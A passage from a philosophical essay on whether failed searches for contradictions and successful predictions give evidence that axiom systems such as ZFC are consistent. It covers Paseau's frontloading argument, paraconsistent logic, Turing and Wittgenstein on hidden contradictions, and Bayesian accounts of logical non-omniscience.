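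Monroe Eskew raised a related problem on the same list. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC plus the Riemann hypothesis, or in ZFC plus its negation, so the absence of contradictions seems to support both. Taylor (2013), in *A proof that ZFC has no any omega-models*, replied that large cardinals are a different case. If ZFC is consistent with a measurable cardinal (one kind of large cardinal), it is also consistent without one, so only the theory with the measurable cardinal carries an extra risk of inconsistency. Nothing similar holds for the Riemann hypothesis. But there isn't really a problem here, because both extended systems are consistent if ZFC can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, and the two failed searches make that slightly more probable.

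### False theorems as well as contradictions

Chow had used a parity argument himself four years earlier, against Weaver. Weaver thought that ZFC was probably consistent but probably not *arithmetically sound*. A system is arithmetically sound if every statement it proves about whole numbers is true. A system can be consistent without being sound. Suppose T is a consistent system with enough arithmetic, and we add the axiom that T is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T can't refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent, but it proves the false statement that T is inconsistent.

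Weaver argued that soundness is a very rare property among systems of axioms and that we have no particular reason to think ZFC has it. Chow (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, replied that rarity gives us no probability unless we have some reason to treat ZFC as a random choice. He added that people have also looked hard for false theorems of ZFC and haven't found any, so if our experience supports consistency, it should support soundness in the same way. Weaver replied in the same thread, "How would we know?"

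Suppose that ZFC is consistent but proves that a certain program eventually stops, when in fact the program runs forever. Running it would never expose the error, because it might always stop later. ZFC can't also prove that the program runs forever, because it would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent but unsound, the probability that ordinary mathematics reveals no false theorem is exactly 1, although stronger axioms might reveal one. Chow's parallel between soundness and consistency therefore fails, because a contradiction can be recognised once somebody has found it. Belief in soundness has to come from something like the iterative conception of sets.

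### Checked cases are small cases

Gottlob Frege distrusted induction in arithmetic. In 1884, arguing against John Stuart Mill, he observed that scientists can treat one place or time as just as good as another, whereas position in the number series makes a difference. Paseau reads him as holding that no finite number of checked cases could justify an arithmetical generalisation. Alan Baker (2007), whom Paseau quotes, defends a narrower objection. The numbers anyone has checked are all *minute*, meaning that we could write them in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but not exponents of exponents. Baker argues that this makes them a poor guide to the rest.

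An example from number theory gives this worry some support. The logarithmic integral is a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and it was too high in every case anyone had checked. J. E. Littlewood nevertheless proved in the 1910s that it is sometimes too low. The first such case is below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, but it may still be far too large for a computer to reach by counting primes.

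Small cases can also be the ones where a conjecture is most likely to fail. People have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, and larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. Computer evidence suggests that every even number above 100,000 is such a sum in at least 500 ways. So if there is an exception, it is probably small, and checking small numbers is a severe test.

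Paseau extends the worry to proofs. Every ZFC proof that anyone has produced is short enough for a person or a computer to write down, or at least to sketch, and short proofs are unrepresentative of longer ones. If the shortest proof of a contradiction in a system has L symbols, no shorter proof reaches a contradiction, but many longer ones do, since one can pad out the first or combine it with other theorems.

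One reply to Baker is that scientific samples have the same defect. All the ravens that anybody has observed were close to us in space and time, and we still generalise from them. Paseau is sympathetic but doubts that this would move Baker, who can say that the differences between numbers and ravens matter more than the similarity. He gets further by asking what exactly the sceptic objects to. Suppose someone tests a vaccine only on children under ten. People might hesitate to recommend it for everybody for different reasons, and Paseau describes three kinds of sceptic to match:

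- The *c-sceptic* (for "comparative") thinks that larger cases are always better evidence, as if forty-year-olds made better test subjects than thirty-year-olds, and fifty-year-olds better still.
- The *s-sceptic* (for "small") thinks that small cases are peculiar, as if young children reacted to vaccines in their own way. Adults of any age would do.
- The *u-sceptic* (for "unrepresentative") objects to drawing all the cases from one range, wherever it is. Testing only people in their thirties would be no improvement, and what we need is a mixture of ages.

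If "small" means below 10¹⁰⁰, and someone has checked ten billion numbers between 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰⁰, the s-sceptic does not object to these numbers. The u-sceptic still objects that they come from one narrow range, and the c-sceptic would have preferred larger ones.

### Frontloading, and how far it reaches

Paseau's main challenge to these sceptics is the frontloading argument discussed earlier, that if every further case adds some support and support has a maximum, almost all of it comes from an initial stretch of cases. Suppose support is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and I(n) is the support from checking every case from 0 to n. As n grows, I(n) approaches a limit l. By the definition of a limit, for any small margin, say 0.01, there is a number N such that I(N) is within 0.01 of l. All the cases after N together therefore add less than 0.01.

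If l is 0.8, the cases up to N provide more than 0.79 of support, and the infinitely many later cases together provide less than 0.01. This is a problem for the c-sceptic, who thinks that later cases should count for more. But an s-sceptic or a u-sceptic can accept every step of the argument and reply that N is far larger than any number we have checked.

Paseau's second argument is a stronger challenge to the s-sceptic. Paseau divides the numbers into equal blocks, with all the small numbers in the first. The probability that the generalisation holds is the probability that the first block contains no exception, times the probability that the second contains none given that the first doesn't, and so on. If the first factor were below 1 and infinitely many others were no higher than the first, the product would be zero. So anyone who gives the generalisation a positive probability must think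 that all but finitely many later blocks are more likely to contain no exception, given that the earlier blocks contain none, than the first block was.

In Paseau's example, checking the first block raises the probability of the generalisation from 0.7 to 0.701, so at most 248 other blocks can be more likely than the first to contain an exception. He concludes that smallness by itself isn't a sign of bias, and that a size-sceptic would do best to be a u-sceptic.

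In the same example, checking every small number lowers the reasoner's chance of an exception only from 0.3 to 0.299, which gives little reassurance about consistency. Those 248 blocks are a tiny fraction of all the blocks, but they could contain nearly all of the remaining risk, and they could be the next 248 the reasoner checks.

We can apply this to proofs by ordering them by length. Suppose somebody has checked every proof of up to a billion symbols (in reality, even 100 symbols is out of reach), and two logicians each began with a probability of 0.5 that the system was consistent. One thought that if the system had a contradiction, there was a 90% chance that the shortest would have fewer than a billion symbols, so her m is 0.1 and her probability of consistency rises to about 0.91. The other put that chance at 10%, so his m is 0.9 and his probability rises to only about 0.53. Frontloading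 is true of both, because for each of them there is some length beyond which further checking would hardly change the probability. She has nearly reached that length while he is still far from it, and we can't tell from the argument which of them is right.

Someone may also doubt a particular axiom rather than long proofs. Paseau considers a person who suspects replacement, for example, and who therefore puts all the proofs that don't need it before those that do. The first group is infinite, so the frontloading argument no longer guarantees that an initial stretch of the whole ordering carries most of the support. The person might be nearly certain that the first group is harmless and still have serious doubts about the second. Paseau points out that reordering the proofs doesn't change the probability that all of them are harmless, so the ordering only reflects a suspicion the person already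 had. But if that suspicion is reasonable, finding no contradiction in ordinary mathematics that avoids replacement does little to remove it.

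## The case that an inconsistent system can still predict well

An agent that stops deriving consequences early may predict very well from axioms that contradict each other. Every real agent stops early, because most consequences take too long to derive. The commenter who raised explosion in the forum exchange assumed that an agent with an inconsistent formal system could predict nothing, which is true of an agent that accepts every consequence of its axioms but not necessarily of a real one. If real agents can predict well from inconsistent axioms, even a large number of good predictions is weak evidence of consistency.

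### Two forecasters with the same axioms

Suppose that Ruth and Tom forecast tomorrow's weather in a river valley. They read a barometer today and share six axioms:

1. If the barometer is falling, it will rain tomorrow.
2. If the barometer isn't falling, it will stay dry.
3. If it rains, the river will rise.
4. If the river rises, the lower meadow will flood.
5. If the lower meadow floods, there will be fog.
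6. If there is fog, it will stay dry.

Fog often comes with calm, dry weather, so even the last axiom looks reasonable. On a day when the barometer is falling, axiom 1 gives rain in one step of *modus ponens*. Axioms 3 to 6 then lead from rain to a high river, a flooded meadow, fog and a dry day, so the fifth step contradicts the first. Explosion takes two more steps. From "it will rain", we can infer "it will rain or frogs will fall from the sky", and since it will stay dry, we can conclude that frogs will fall.

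Ruth accepts every consequence of the axioms and Monday's barometer reading, so she expects rain, no rain and every other outcome. She doesn't recover when the barometer rises again, because Monday's reading is still in her records, and a contradiction about Monday also proves every statement about Friday. Tom accepts only what he can derive within k steps of *modus ponens*. With k = 1 he forecasts rain, and with k = 4 he also forecasts the river, the flood and the fog. The inconsistency doesn't affect his forecasts until k reaches 5.

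Tom may not discover the problem by looking out of the window. If it rains, at least one of axioms 3 to 6 must be false that day, because together they lead from rain to no rain. If the meadow doesn't flood, Tom (with k = 4) has made a wrong forecast and knows there is a problem. But the false axiom may be the last one, in a valley where rain and fog occur together. Then all four of his forecasts come true every time, and only the fifth step would produce a wrong one.

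If Ruth is unsure about some piece of mathematics, accepting every consequence causes problems for her even when her axioms are consistent. LessWrong's introduction to *logical uncertainty* gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd. Ruth assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, but one of them contradicts the definition of π. If she supposes that answer, she can derive anything, including that the bet will pay her a billion dollars. She would then value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. So anyone reasoning sensibly about undecided mathematics has to ignore some consequences, as Tom does.

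### What ten correct forecasts show

Suppose ten daily forecasts of "rain" or "dry" all come true. A consistent theory that gave each correct outcome probability 1 gave the whole record probability 1. An inconsistent system in which every statement is provable proves both outcomes every day, so we need a convention for turning its proofs into probabilities. The natural one is to split the probability evenly, which gives each correct outcome 1/2 and the record 1/1,024. The ten forecasts therefore favour the consistent theory by 1,024 to 1. If that theory had given each correct outcome only 90%, the record would have had a probability of about 0.35 under it, and the ratio would still be about 357 to 1.

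When Tom stops at k = 1 and makes the same ten forecasts, his axioms and the rival give the record the same probability, so the ratio is 1. Another thousand correct forecasts would leave it at 1.

In practice we don't know which kind of inconsistent system we might have. Suppose someone gives a system a 50% chance of being consistent, a 25% chance of having exploded already, and a 25% chance of containing a contradiction that nobody is close to deriving. After the ten forecasts, these become about 67%, 0.03% and 33%. No number of such forecasts can raise the probability of consistency above two-thirds. The rise to 67% came from ruling out an exploded system, which anyone could have done on the first day by checking whether the system forecast both rain and no rain.

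Successful prediction is strong evidence that a system has not visibly collapsed, but very weak evidence that it has no hidden contradictions. Deriving a forecast does search a small part of the system's proofs, where a contradiction might turn up, but whether the forecast then comes true adds almost nothing to that search.

### People who have done it

Mathematicians and physicists have obtained good results from conflicting assumptions. To find the slope of the curve y = x² at x = 3, early users of calculus would increase x by a tiny amount ε. This changes y from 9 to 9 + 6ε + ε², and dividing the increase in y by ε gives 6 + ε. They then treated ε as zero and got 6, which is correct, even though they could divide by ε only if it wasn't zero. George Berkeley criticized this kind of reasoning in 1734, but mathematicians kept getting correct answers from it for most of a century before they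 had a satisfactory replacement.

The logicians Bryson Brown and Graham Priest model such reasoning in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). Their method splits the assumptions into chunks and lets only some information pass, or permeate, from one chunk to another. In the example, one chunk contains the assumption that ε isn't zero and yields the slope 6 + ε. Only that formula passes to another chunk, which contains the assumption that ε is zero and yields 6. If "ε isn't zero" passed too, the second chunk would contain a contradiction, and every formula would follow from it. Somebody therefore has to decide what may pass, and for the calculus we know the right decision partly because we know the right answers.

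The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises another objection. Anyone who believes a conclusion reached by chunk and permeate should believe all the premises equally, so there should be an argument that uses them together. On this view, the method describes how people discover results but doesn't justify them. The history of Paul Dirac's delta function, to which Mortensen, Priest and Benham apply the method, fits this objection fairly well. The function is zero everywhere except at a single point but encloses an area of 1. No ordinary function can do this, but physicists calculated with it for decades. Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions then gave it a rigorous and apparently consistent basis, though a considerably more complex one.

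If these examples stood alone, I would caution that we remember the inconsistent methods that somebody later repaired.

A method that gave bad results would be less well known today. Also, neither the early calculus nor Dirac's function was a formal system, and their users relied on trained judgement about which steps to avoid.

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is a similar case. It relied on classical electrodynamics but had electrons circling without giving off energy, which classical electrodynamics forbids. It still predicted the main wavelengths of light from hydrogen, and physicists didn't use it to infer arbitrary claims about electrons. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject explosion. Caret and Pinder both assume that people have at least some reason to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. If explosion is valid, anyone with an unnoticed contradiction among their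 beliefs has a reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Pinder finds this absurd and therefore rejects explosion. Caret argues that scientists infer selectively from inconsistent theories, and that the best explanation is that explosion is invalid.

Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, thinks their shared assumption is more controversial than they suppose, but he argues that no absurdity follows even if we grant it. To use explosion deliberately, a reasoner has to see that her premises would support any conclusion, including the opposite of the one she draws. She can then see that the premises have no bearing on whether her conclusion is true. She therefore loses whatever reason explosion gave her when she tries to use it, and Sgaravatti calls such reasons "inert". So Bohr's colleagues needed only a minimum of good sense to avoid absurd inferences, and we don't have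 to change the logic to explain why they did.

This seems right about deliberate explosion, but Sgaravatti sets aside the person who exploits an inconsistency in a long argument without realising it. Such a person believes she has reasoned properly from premises she was entitled to believe. This is the dangerous case for anyone who relies on predictions, and Turing pressed it long ago.

### Could a bridge fall down?

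In 1939 Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics in Cambridge. Wittgenstein thought that people worried too much about contradictions. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he isn't lying, and from that it follows that he is. Wittgenstein asked what harm this did. He agreed that a calculus in which anything follows would be useless, but he advised against drawing any conclusions from a contradiction.

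Turing replied that one could get round this rule and reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. The four-line proof of explosion supports him, since it uses P and not-P on separate lines and never joins them into one statement. Sgaravatti concedes the point and suggests a better rule, which allows only conclusions that follow from some consistent subset of the inconsistent premises.

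In the valley example, this rule blocks the conclusion about frogs but doesn't resolve the conflict over rain. The barometer reading and axiom 1 are consistent, and they imply that it will rain. Axioms 3 to 6 are also consistent, and they imply that it won't, because supposing that it will rain leads to the conclusion that it won't. So the rule allows both forecasts. To apply it, we also have to know which selections are consistent, which is what we wanted to find out.

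Turing was more worried about applications. In the excerpt in *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (2013), he says that you can't be confident about applying a calculus "until you know that there are no hidden contradictions in it", and that otherwise a bridge may fall down. Wittgenstein answered that a bridge falls because the engineers used a wrong law of nature or somebody calculated wrongly. Matthíasson (2020) recounts in *Contradictions and falling bridges* that Turing had a different case in mind, in which clerks use a logical system to build a bridge, the bridge falls, and someone later finds a contradiction in the system. Turing said that a person who had learned to multiply in Frege's symbolism could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong multiplication. Wittgenstein replied that we wouldn't call this multiplying.

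The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing. In his version, the engineers recheck their data and physical theories and find no errors, because they followed the rules of the calculus correctly and the fault lies in the calculus itself. Matthíasson replies that this overlooks Wittgenstein's advice to forbid drawing conclusions from a contradiction. Under that rule, an engineer who draws such a conclusion has miscalculated, and a careful check will find the error like any other.

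Matthíasson's defence works for engineers who adopted a suitable logic before they started. It doesn't help those who use classical logic, as most would, because classical logic allows every step they took. Turing is therefore right that someone can reach a false result before anyone notices the contradiction. The valley's lock-keeper, for example, might reason only from axioms 3 to 6, conclude that it won't rain, and leave the gates as they are. She would never derive the opposite forecast that would have warned her.

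For numerical results, though, the danger is more limited than Turing's remark suggests, because the proof of an absurd theorem can't be much shorter than the shortest proof of a contradiction. If the shortest contradiction takes a billion symbols, no clerk will get 12 × 12 = 145 from a page of valid steps. A false result can still slip through if the contradiction is short enough to reach and nobody checks the result in another way. The protection is also weaker when the calculation that would refute a false result is enormous, and it is absent when no calculation can refute the claim.

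### Containing the explosion

Wittgenstein predicted that mathematicians would one day investigate calculi containing contradictions and be "proud of having emancipated themselves from consistency". Hewitt (2013) quotes this in *"Hidden" contradictions* and points out that such calculi now have their own conferences. Logicians have found several ways to stop a contradiction from making every statement provable, but each has a drawback.

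A paraconsistent logic blocks the spread by changing the rules, usually by dropping disjunctive syllogism, the last step in the four-line proof of explosion. People use this step constantly: the keys are in the coat or on the desk, they aren't in the coat, so they are on the desk. Most paraconsistent logicians therefore allow it where the premises are consistent, but Sgaravatti notes that a reasoner who wrongly takes a situation to be consistent is then open to explosion again. If Ruth adopted such a logic, she would stop expecting frogs and could keep her forecasts on unrelated matters, but she would still expect both rain and no rain, so she wouldn't have the rain forecast she wanted.

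In the 1970s, Robert Meyer developed R#, a system that combines the usual axioms for whole numbers with a weaker, paraconsistent logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, elementary methods can show that even if R# contains a contradiction, the contradiction can't affect numerical calculations. The argument uses models in which the numbers go round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with two hours, 0 and 2 coincide, and "0 = 2" is both true and false in the model. But 0 and 1 remain distinct, so "0 = 1" is not true in the model. Every theorem of R# is true in the model, so R# can't prove 0 = 1. It can't prove 12 × 12 = 145 either, because 144 and 145 fall on different hours.

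This is close to the assurance that Turing wanted, and it doesn't require ruling out contradictions first. Meyer also hoped that R# would contain all of classical Peano arithmetic, which would have given a new proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. R# doesn't contain all of it, so anyone who switches to R# loses some ordinary theorems.

Statements of probability can conflict as well. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.7 or more and another puts the chance of no rain at 0.4 or more. These minimums add up to 1.1, so the forecasters can't both be right. In *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026) explore two remedies. One is a paraconsistent logic that allows *modus ponens* only when the conditional is a theorem of the underlying logic. The other is to weaken the statements by an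 amount that depends on how badly they conflict. Here, lowering both minimums by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, is just enough to restore consistency. But if one forecaster was right, weakening her statement discards part of what she knew.

Other logicians start from the reasoner's limits. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, describe an agent with a finite list of beliefs that changes with each tick of a clock. The agent can add consequences of what it believed one tick earlier. When a sentence and its negation both appear on the list, the agent records a contradiction, and strict rules limit what it may derive from the pair.

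Anderson and colleagues give the example of Fred, who believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that if John is from the Midwest then he is unhappy. Until Fred concludes that John is unhappy, his beliefs seem consistent to him. The researchers represent this by treating two occurrences of "John is happy" as though they might be different sentences, so that Fred has a coherent picture of the world even though his beliefs conflict. In classical logic a conclusion stays proved whatever else is derived, but an agent like Fred may have to withdraw one at the next time step.

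Fred also has to decide which belief to give up. Gogoladze (2016), in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents*, criticises paraconsistent logics for not distinguishing contradictions that an agent should fix from those it may reasonably tolerate. In her first model, the agent drops a belief when it notices a conflict, but all its beliefs are equally plausible, so it may drop and re-add the same one repeatedly. She therefore has the agent store evidence and work out its beliefs from it, so that the beliefs contain no explicit contradiction even when the evidence does.

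*A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a workshop paper by Gutsche from July 2026, gives an everyday example of inconsistent beliefs. Someone pays €10 a month for a subscription that takes 50% off everything, spends €100 a year on discounted purchases, and believes that the subscription saves money. It costs €120 a year and saves €100, but the person hasn't done the sum. Gutsche represents an agent by a store of beliefs and a function that gives everything the agent can infer from them. The function may miss valid conclusions or even include invalid ones. She shows that the standard possible-worlds models of belief fit exactly those agents whose deduction is complete.

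Her function must produce nothing new when the agent's conclusions are fed back into it. Tom's rule breaks this condition, because if he stores his forecast of fog and reasons on from there, he reaches "dry" in one more step. Gutsche instead limits which inferences an agent makes. In her example, Alice thinks that Bob calls a restaurant cheap whenever she finds it cheap, and that she finds a restaurant expensive whenever Bob calls it cheap. Alice uses the first belief to translate into Bob's terms and the second to translate back, but never uses both together, so she doesn't notice that they conflict over any restaurant she finds cheap. The model can describe almost any limited reasoner, so it offers little guidance on how one ought to reason.

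Gutsche also cites experiments in which agents revised such translations whenever communication failed. The agents always ended up consistent as long as each eventually used all its translations, even if they never knew they had been inconsistent. This is encouraging for the forum post's agent, which was also supposed to learn from consequences, but a formal system has infinitely many theorems, so no agent could ever use them all.

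A 2021 proposal on LessWrong discounts each step of inference by a chance of error. Suppose each step is 99% reliable and we multiply these figures along a proof. If a contradiction is a thousand steps away, the absurdities that follow from it get a confidence of about 0.00004, which is too low to do harm. In the valley, however, "rain" gets 0.99, "dry" gets 0.95 and the frogs still get 0.93. Since "rain" and "dry" can't both be right, a sensible reasoner would conclude that one of the axioms is wrong, but the discount alone doesn't require that conclusion.

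The discount also lowers confidence in sound reasoning. A correct theorem with a thousand-step proof gets the same 0.00004, although mathematicians rightly trust many long proofs after checking them. Checking makes each step more reliable, which restores confidence in the theorem, but it restores confidence in the absurdities equally, because their steps are also valid and the fault is in the axioms. If a machine checks proofs with an error rate of one in a trillion steps, the consequences of a contradiction that takes a billion steps to derive still get a confidence of 0.999.

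## The case that ordinary probability theory cannot register the evidence

The usual axioms of probability require a reasoner to give probability 1 to any sentence that follows from what they already accept, however long the proof is. A reasoner who obeys these axioms therefore never has a useful miss probability m, which undermines the argument that a failed search raises the probability of consistency.

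### Coherent probabilities

Let B be the base theory, the system in which a reasoner works when it judges another system T. Suppose B contains at least Robinson arithmetic, so that it proves the result of any finite calculation. An assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is a *coherent* probability over B if it meets two conditions:

1. Every sentence that B proves has probability 1.
2. If B proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

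It follows that any sentence B refutes has probability 0, and that if B proves "if A, then C", then C is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe coherence in terms of completions. A completion of B is a consistent way of marking every sentence true or false, with everything B proves marked true. A coherent probability spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true.

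Coherence is usually defended by an argument about betting. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls degrees of belief coherent if no series of bets made according to them would lose in every possible state of the world. Since a logical truth holds in every possible state, anyone who bets against one is bound to lose. So coherence seems to require logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate logical omniscience with Alexei, who can hold the whole of the video game he is playing in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a button.

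Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real people can be less sure of the digit.

### What a coherent reasoner learns from a failed search

Suppose somebody establishes Con(T, n) by checking every proof in T of up to n symbols and finding no contradiction. The effect on a coherent reasoner depends on whether T and B are consistent.

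If both are consistent, Con(T, n) is true for every n, and a finite calculation verifies each instance. B proves the result of that calculation, so Con(T, n) had probability 1 before the search. The new probability of Con(T) is therefore

> P(Con(T) and Con(T, n)) / P(Con(T, n)) = P(Con(T)) / 1 = P(Con(T)),

which is what it was before.

The reasoner may still be unsure about Con(T), since B may be unable to prove it, but no search could change that doubt. Some completions of B make Con(T) false, yet even these make Con(T, n) true for every ordinary number n. The length of their "contradiction" is what logicians call a non-standard number, which is greater than every ordinary number. So m is exactly 1 for a search of any length.

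If B is consistent and T isn't, some proof in T ends in a contradiction, and the shortest such proof has, say, a billion symbols. Checking it is a finite calculation, so B proves that T is inconsistent, and Con(T) has probability 0 before anyone starts searching. A search that stops at a million symbols finds no contradiction and leaves the probability at 0.

If B is inconsistent, it proves both 0 = 1 and its negation, so both sentences must have probability 1. B also proves that they exclude each other, so the probability that at least one is true must be 2, and no coherent probability exists. When someone uses ZFC to judge ZFC, T and B are the same system, so they will be in this position if ZFC is inconsistent.

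So a failed search never raises a coherent probability of consistency. Oddly, it also follows that if a coherent reasoner gives Con(T) any probability above 0, then T is consistent, because otherwise the probability would be 0. An outsider who knew that the reasoner was coherent could take even a probability of 50% as conclusive proof that T is consistent. Nobody's actual doubts about ZFC work like this, since a person who is 95% confident that ZFC is consistent presumably thinks there is some chance that someone will one day derive a contradiction from it.

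In *Bayesianism in Math*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) gives a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis. If the axioms prove or refute the hypothesis, its probability is already 1 or 0. If they do neither, its probability can be in between, but learning new theorems can't change it, since those theorems already had probability 1.

The problem remains under an alternative Shalizi considers, which assigns probabilities only to sentences that are easy to deduce from the axioms and puts upper and lower bounds on the rest. Every sentence with a probability would still have probability 0 or 1, so the bounds for an unsettled conjecture would be 0 and 1. Dropping the axiom that lets us add up infinitely many probabilities doesn't help either, because any proof has only finitely many steps.

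I think the argument is sound, but a failed search can still be evidence for a reasoner who didn't already know how it would turn out. When a dealer turns over a card, a player who has already seen every card in the deck learns nothing, but everybody else does. The formula with c and m therefore requires a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. Such a reasoner can't meet the first condition for coherence, and unless something replaces that condition, c and m could be any numbers.

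### Hacking: coherence with what you have worked out

Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the modern theory of personal probability, noticed the difficulty. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) opens with Savage's remark that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

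Hacking's solution is to weaken the requirements. *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (Corfield, 2001) describes the weaker end of Hacking's scale, "realistic personalism", on which you may give a positive probability to anything you don't know to be false. On Hacking's strict standard for knowledge, you can know p, that p implies q, and that *modus ponens* is valid, and still not know q because you never put them together.

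Suppose that Nora hasn't searched T's proofs. She gives Con(T) a probability of 0.5 and Con(T, 1000) a probability of 0.9. She has noticed that Con(T) implies Con(T, 1000), so she keeps the first probability no higher than the second. Of her 0.5 doubt about T, 0.1 is for contradictions of up to 1,000 symbols and 0.4 is for longer ones, so her m is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If somebody searches all the proofs of up to 1,000 symbols and finds no contradiction, her probability for Con(T) rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Nora can start with 0.9 for Con(T, 1000), unlike an omniscient reasoner, because she hasn't done the calculation.

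A bookmaker who had found a contradiction of 900 symbols could exploit her by selling her a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if Con(T, 1000) is true. She would lose her 90 cents in every possible state of the world. Corfield replies that people who bet against somebody better informed also lose on physics and on the date of the next election, and nobody calls them irrational for that. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the betting argument for omniscience.

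A more serious problem is that realistic personalism rules out so little. If Nora hasn't noticed that a search up to 1,000 symbols covers everything in a search up to 500, she can give Con(T, 1000) a probability of 0.9 and Con(T, 500) only 0.8. Corfield discusses someone who gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.6. You can show them that 7 × 13 = 91, but it isn't clear whether you have exposed an inconsistency in their beliefs or taught them something. If every such case counts as teaching, almost any set of beliefs is acceptable until someone examines it.

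Hacking adds that people should maximise expected utility, which means doing reasoning that is useful and takes little effort. Corfield points out that this applies to looking as well as thinking. Under logical omniscience, you must do an unreasonable amount of reasoning before you bet, but you needn't even look down before betting on the colour of your socks. Nora could use the utility principle to decide whether a search is worth doing, but not to judge whether 0.9 was a sensible number beforehand.

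### Garber: learning an implication as if it were a fact

Garber came to the problem of logical omniscience through another problem in the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour had pointed out that scientists often support new theories with old observations. In 1915, for example, Albert Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. If an observation is already certain, it has probability 1 with or without the theory, so conditioning on it leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Conditioning on Con(T, n) likewise changes nothing for a coherent reasoner, who already gives it probability 1.

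According to Garber, discovering that the theory implied the observation raised Einstein's confidence in it. But a logically omniscient physicist can't make such a discovery, since they know what a theory implies as soon as they think of it. Garber finds it absurd that coherence makes ignorance of logic irrational while allowing ignorance of everything else. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

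He considers two ways for a reasoner to learn that A implies C. One is to set the probability of C given A to 1 and then repair its other beliefs until they are as coherent as it can make them. This makes coherence a distant goal, so the theorems of probability no longer apply to anyone's present beliefs. It also gives very little guidance, because there are many ways to repair them.

Garber prefers to condition on "A implies C" as one would condition on an observation. To leave room for doubt about it, he treats "A implies C" as an unanalysed sentence, like "it is raining", so the probability function does not represent whatever makes it true. He then restores some of the sentence's usual meaning by requiring that anyone certain of both A and "A implies C" also be certain of C.

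nLab, an online wiki for mathematics and philosophy, has an example by Corfield of learning in this way. You need a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and with your shaky calculus you arrive at one that you think is 50% likely to be right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring. What you have learned is that your formula implies it. If you gave a probability of 0.1 to the formula's being wrong and still passing this check, your confidence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. In the terms used for consistency, m was 0.2.

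From the search, Nora learns the sentence "the axioms of B imply Con(T, 1000)". She accepts the axioms and initially gives this sentence a probability of 0.9. When the search finds no contradiction, she conditions on the sentence, becomes certain of Con(T, 1000), and raises her probability for Con(T) to 0.56, as before.

Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". For standard systems, one can write Con(T, 1000) in that logic alone. We use one letter for each claim such as "the 17th place holds a bracket", which takes 20,000 letters for 1,000 places and 20 symbols, and more letters to record the steps of checking a proof. A very long formula can then express that no way of filling the places makes a correct proof of 0 = 1. If Con(T, 1000) is true, this formula is a truth-functional tautology, and Garber's reasoner gives it probability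 1 from the start. Garber's theory is therefore flawed as a theory of evidence, because whether the reasoner can learn anything from the search depends on how the question happens to be written.

Philosophers have mostly raised other objections. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties and can't solve the problem of old evidence. Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, finds later versions, which allow the theory to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, either unsound or under-motivated. A standard worry is that learning that a theory implies an old observation may not raise confidence in the theory. This matters less for consistency, because Nora knows that Con(T) implies Con(T, 1000), so learning Con(T, 1000) can't count against Con(T).

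### Gaifman: coherence over a short list

Haim Gaifman proposed another repair in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences and the logical connections that the reasoner can handle. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the notion of coherence to his earlier work.

Nora's stock might contain Con(T), Con(T, 1000) and Con(T, 2000), together with the fact that each longer search includes the shorter one. She could then divide her probability like this:

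| Shortest contradiction in T | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 symbols | 0.1 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 symbols | 0.1 |
| More than 2,000 symbols | 0.3 |
| None | 0.5 |

These numbers are coherent over her stock. A failed search up to 1,000 symbols removes the first row and raises the probability of Con(T) to about 0.56, and a failed search up to 2,000 raises it to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Unlike realistic personalism, coherence over the stock prevents her from giving a longer search a better chance of finding no contradiction than a shorter one. This approach also seems close to what people do when they estimate the probability that ZFC is consistent, since they think about a few sentences and ignore almost all the others.

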